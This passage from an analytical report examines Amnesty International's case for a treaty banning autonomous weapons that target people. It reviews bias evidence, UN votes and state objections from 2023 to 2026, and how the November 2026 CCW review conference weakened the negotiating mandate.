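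Amnesty's concern about bias starts with the large databases in which many police forces link biometric data, such as faces, to criminal records. Amnesty considers it "a short step" to feed these into a weapon that targets suspects. It cites a UN warning that facial recognition can lead to profiling by ethnicity, race, national origin or gender. Human Rights Watch describes a study of three commercial systems that classified people by gender. Their error rates never exceeded 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were over 20 percent in one system and over 34 percent in the other two. In another test, an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. With more data, it made the same mistake with greater confidence.

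These were not tests of weapons, and newer systems may do better. Sinclair expects objective programming to be much less biased than human officers, but acknowledges in a footnote that programmers can build their own biases into software. Even accurate recognition would not correct a criminal database in which some groups are overrepresented because police have targeted them more. Human Rights Watch notes that gathering more data on those groups could put them under more surveillance. The evidence on bias supports strict limits on biometric targeting, but Amnesty needs its other arguments to justify banning a crude weapon that fired at anyone who moved.

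### Amnesty USA's case for acting early

Sabeh published the Amnesty USA article on 9 May 2025, three days before UN consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. The article gives three reasons for a full ban on anti-personnel systems in both war and policing. It argues that algorithms that categorise people carry biases from their training data, that killing people by automated sensor reduces them to objects, and that international law requires an accountable human to decide whether to kill or deliberately injure someone.

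The last and most ambitious reason is Sabeh's conclusion that autonomous force against people "can never comply" with human rights law and humanitarian law. For war, *Warfare* describes a continuing controversy over whether machines can, or ever will, distinguish combatants from civilians and meet the other requirements of humanitarian law. If existing law already clearly prohibited all these weapons, the treaty would mainly confirm the ban. Otherwise, it would create one, and the case for it would depend more on Amnesty's ethical arguments.

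Sabeh also argues that states need to act before the weapons spread, because once armies and police forces are used to them, effective limits would be "politically, if not practically, impossible". *Warfare* raises the opposite worry, that lawmakers find it hard to regulate technology that does not exist yet or may look very different in five years. Amnesty's proposed treaty would reduce that problem by tying the anti-personnel ban to how a weapon chooses its targets. The ban would cover a sensor that nobody has invented yet if it were used to pick out people.

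## Where governments disagree with Amnesty, and what has happened since

Governments explained their votes on the draft resolution in the First Committee on 1 November 2023, and their explanations are in the UN General Assembly's verbatim record. Opponents and reluctant supporters made many of the same points. They disagreed with Amnesty about whether autonomous weapons need new law, which forum should make it and how urgent it is. Governments were still arguing about all three questions in November 2026.

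### The objections in 2023

Russia's delegate told the Committee before the vote that the draft was "aimed at undermining" the CCW expert group, which he called "the only and best forum" for the subject. He said the group included all the key states researching these weapons and balanced humanitarian concerns against defence interests. He also called the draft one-sided because it mentioned only the benefits of new technology in general. He said speakers in Geneva had used concrete examples to show that autonomous weapons help with defence, terrorist threats and mines, and that Russia believed they could also make fewer errors than human operators.

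Russia also objected to an "undue focus" on human rights and ethics, and Iran considered human rights out of place in any First Committee document. China and Israel wanted to confine the debate to lethal systems, and Israel warned that dropping the word "lethal" would broaden the discussion and slow it down. These objections are a particular problem for Amnesty because a treaty that left out both human rights law and less lethal weapons would hardly affect the police.

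India voted no on narrower grounds, and its delegate did not rule out a treaty. He said the CCW was the right place to balance military necessity against humanitarian needs, and that states first had to agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. He complained that the draft used concepts that states had not agreed on, such as regional stability, and that parallel processes duplicated effort and resources.

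Several states that voted yes shared India's worry about a second forum. The United States welcomed the Secretary-General's report as a contribution to the Geneva talks, but said it did not support "the creation of a parallel process". Australia took almost the same position. South Korea warned against "an arbitrary deadline", presumably referring to Guterres's target of 2026. Poland doubted that other forums had the technical and diplomatic capacity. Türkiye, which abstained, acknowledged that the drafters had strengthened the references to the CCW but still saw a risk of a competing process.

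Other supporters wanted much more than the resolution offered. Egypt favoured banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating other military uses of AI. It blamed the lack of results in Geneva on states that believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology. Pakistan wanted a new protocol with prohibitions and regulations, but wanted the CCW to produce it.

### Whether new law is needed

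Russia said that international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be updated". Israel called humanitarian law a sufficient framework for any future use of them. Türkiye also thought existing law was enough, but its reason was that weapons outside meaningful human control already conflict with humanitarian law, and that the Geneva Conventions prohibit those that are indiscriminate by nature.

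Governments that agree existing law is sufficient don't necessarily agree on what it prohibits. Russia emphasised that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than people, while Türkiye treated a lack of human control as a legal defect in itself. This disagreement is a fairly good argument for writing the rules down, even if they turn out only to restate existing law.

In March 2023 the United States, together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea, proposed draft articles on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. The American delegate said states had to finish this work before they could responsibly negotiate a binding instrument. China, by contrast, supported a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had agreed on definitions.

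Clarifying existing law would not give Amnesty what it wants, however. In 2023 the expert group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which Japan called meaningful. But humanitarian law lets soldiers attack combatants and does not govern ordinary policing, so a text that only explains it is unlikely to ban weapons for targeting people. Amnesty therefore has to defend its anti-personnel ban as a new rule. Egypt came closest to Amnesty's reasoning, saying that an algorithm might determine what is legal but "can never determine what is ethical".

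### The dispute over forum

Amnesty had called for a treaty process outside the CCW since 2021. The argument for staying in the CCW is that the main military powers take part in it and a treaty without them might change little. But any one of them can block a treaty there. From 2024 to 2026, supporters of a treaty worked both inside and outside the CCW.

In August 2024 the Secretary-General published the report that Resolution 78/241 had requested. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it reflects 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups.

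The First Committee approved a second resolution on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In December the full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution set up informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member.

At the consultations in May 2025, many states called for a treaty, and most of them wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2025). This was encouraging for Amnesty, but states had met to exchange views, not to negotiate.

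The third resolution, 80/57, returned the work to the CCW in Geneva, calling on it to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the First Committee's 6 November 2025 vote on the draft as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia.

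In autumn 2026 the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again, and the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support in the Committee had stayed between 156 and 164 for four years. With a majority of that size, the Assembly could have opened negotiations itself, but many of these states still preferred Geneva as the forum.

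### The last expert session and the call for a mandate

In early September 2026, the expert group met in Geneva for its final session before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that, on the last scheduled day, diplomats doubted the group would agree on anything because of American and Russian opposition. The next day, nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, but Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) called the group's report heavily watered down.

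On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including Brazil, France, Germany, Italy and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed that an expert group negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, adds that Britain did not back the call and that the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls.

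Amnesty and Human Rights Watch jointly called for a treaty on 12 November, four days before the conference opened. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that states would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to rapidly advancing military technology if they failed to act decisively. The conference was the next occasion on which states could start negotiations, and the joint call did not mean that Amnesty, which had given up on the CCW five years earlier, had come to prefer Geneva.

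### The November 2026 review conference

On the first day of the conference, Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations got around this by meeting informally all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Most participants wanted much more. A news extract in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. A bloc of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted states to negotiate the treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

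Løvold describes how negotiators weakened the proposed mandate to win over Russia and the United States:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is still in dispute.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing humanitarian law and add rules "where appropriate". Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
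- During the night, this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding.
- By 3:30, after further Russian objections, the word "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

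Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. Under the deal negotiators announced at 4:30, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and an expert group will report back in 2028. The rules the group proposes could be binding or optional, and any CCW member will be able to reject them.

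Russia resisted binding rules most strongly. Stanciuc reports that, according to two EU diplomats, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted them. The first four had voted for Resolution 78/241 in 2023. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, although both had joined the October call for a strict mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

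The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result. States now have a mandate to draft something, so the Swiss description is accurate in a narrow sense. But Russia and the United States gave up very little in agreeing to it, and the mandate postpones the question that has divided the CCW from the start.

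### Whether a treaty made elsewhere would work better

The conference is strong evidence for Amnesty's view that the CCW will not produce the treaty Amnesty wants while Russia and the United States object. It does not show that another forum would do better, because supporters would still have to decide how useful a treaty would be without those two countries.

The treaty on cluster munitions, one of Amnesty's models, gives some idea of the likely membership of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The First Committee voted on a resolution about the cluster munitions treaty at the November 2023 meeting where it approved L.56. The UN General Assembly's record shows 139 votes in favour, one against (Russia) and 35 abstentions. The United States, India, Israel, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, though it has not joined the treaty.

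Some critics of that treaty are governments that Amnesty would want on its side. Egypt objected that states had made it outside the UN. Pakistan said that, on principle, it did not support important arms treaties concluded outside the UN. Brazil had stayed out of the negotiations because it saw them as a rival to the CCW. Yet in 2023 Egypt and Pakistan supported prohibitions on autonomous weapons, and by 2026 Brazil belonged to the bloc that wanted a treaty within a year.

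An independent process could therefore lose some of a treaty's supporters as well as its opponents. Negotiating under the General Assembly would at least meet the objection from Egypt and Pakistan, because the talks would take place within the UN, and a majority could still adopt the result. This gives Amnesty a good reason to prefer the Assembly to the separate conference of willing states it suggested in 2021.

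The failure in Geneva has made a change of forum more likely, but the timing is unclear. Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people will now have to pursue rules elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects them to watch the CCW first. In Global Issues' *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), he says a process like the one that produced the cluster munitions treaty depends on whether the 2027–2028 talks achieve anything and whether the majority is willing to leave if they don't.

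### What became of the anti-personnel ban

Amnesty's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people had dropped out of the Geneva text before the review conference began. In a statement to the expert group's September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the prohibitions "should extend to" such weapons and that the text should refer to international human rights law, so the draft evidently did neither.

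Human Rights Watch nevertheless urged states to adopt the draft and leave these changes for the negotiations. It wanted to keep the draft's existing provisions, including those on bias, accountability and making the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This was a reasonable risk if negotiations were about to start, since states could have added the ban later.

Negotiations did not start. The November decision provides for an instrument under international humanitarian law and does not mention prohibitions. Supporters can still propose an anti-personnel ban in 2027, but they will need the agreement of governments that would not accept the word "restrictions". A ban that also applied to the police would be harder to achieve, given the emphasis on humanitarian law.

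The anti-personnel ban also seems to have had less support than the rest of Amnesty's treaty. In New York in 2025, most treaty supporters wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons. That prohibition is close to Amnesty's proposed ban on systems that rule out meaningful human control, but it would leave predictable weapons that target people legal. Even if Amnesty got the forum it wanted, it would probably still have to persuade many of its allies to accept the anti-personnel ban.

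### Whether the rules can wait

Governments that wanted to go slowly had several reasons. In 2023 Israel said that states should be prudent because people's understanding of the technology could change as it developed. Türkiye feared that a treaty without an agreed definition would be open to abuse, and that rules could restrict access to civilian technologies such as sensors and computer vision. It suggested starting with a code of conduct and confidence-building measures. Brazil, which had chaired the expert group, noted that states hoping to develop these weapons preferred to understand what the weapons could do before accepting limits.

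Amnesty thinks effective rules will be impossible once armies and police forces are accustomed to autonomous weapons. In 2018 its adviser Rasha Abdul Rahim said that advances in weaponry were "far outpacing international law", according to NDTV. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC said in their joint appeal that the risks "have intensified", as PBS reported. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in November that the weapons could soon become widely accessible.

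It is harder to establish whether such weapons are already killing people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says armies are now deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls them "already a reality". But ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reproduces an August news report saying that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed the use of such weapons on the battlefield.

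Global Issues treats drones as the main example of autonomous weapons. It describes heavy casualties from drone strikes in Ukraine and Sudan, including at least 19 people, ten of them children, reportedly killed in Sudan in one weekend, but it gives no evidence that software chose the targets. If a pilot picks out a vehicle and software only steers the drone for the last few seconds, a person has still ordered the strike. The wreckage could look the same as after an autonomous strike, so investigators would probably need the drone's software or its operator's account to tell the two apart.

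The evidence that armies have begun to deploy autonomous weapons is therefore stronger than the evidence that these weapons have killed people in Ukraine. This fits Amnesty's warning fairly well, since the warning is about acting before use becomes widespread. The Pentagon's decision to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026 suggests that there may be little time left to do so.

History does not support the strongest version of the warning, because states banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after armies had used them for decades. But wide use does seem to keep the states that depend on a weapon out of the treaty. In the UN General Assembly's 2023 record, Pakistan described landmines as an integral part of its defence along borders without natural barriers. South Korea cited the security situation on its peninsula, and Cuba said it could not give up mines while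 American hostility continued.

If autonomous weapons follow the same pattern, a later treaty would still be possible, but fewer of the most important military powers would join. The United States and Russia are already reluctant, so the delay to 2028 may most affect governments that have not yet built their defences around these weapons.
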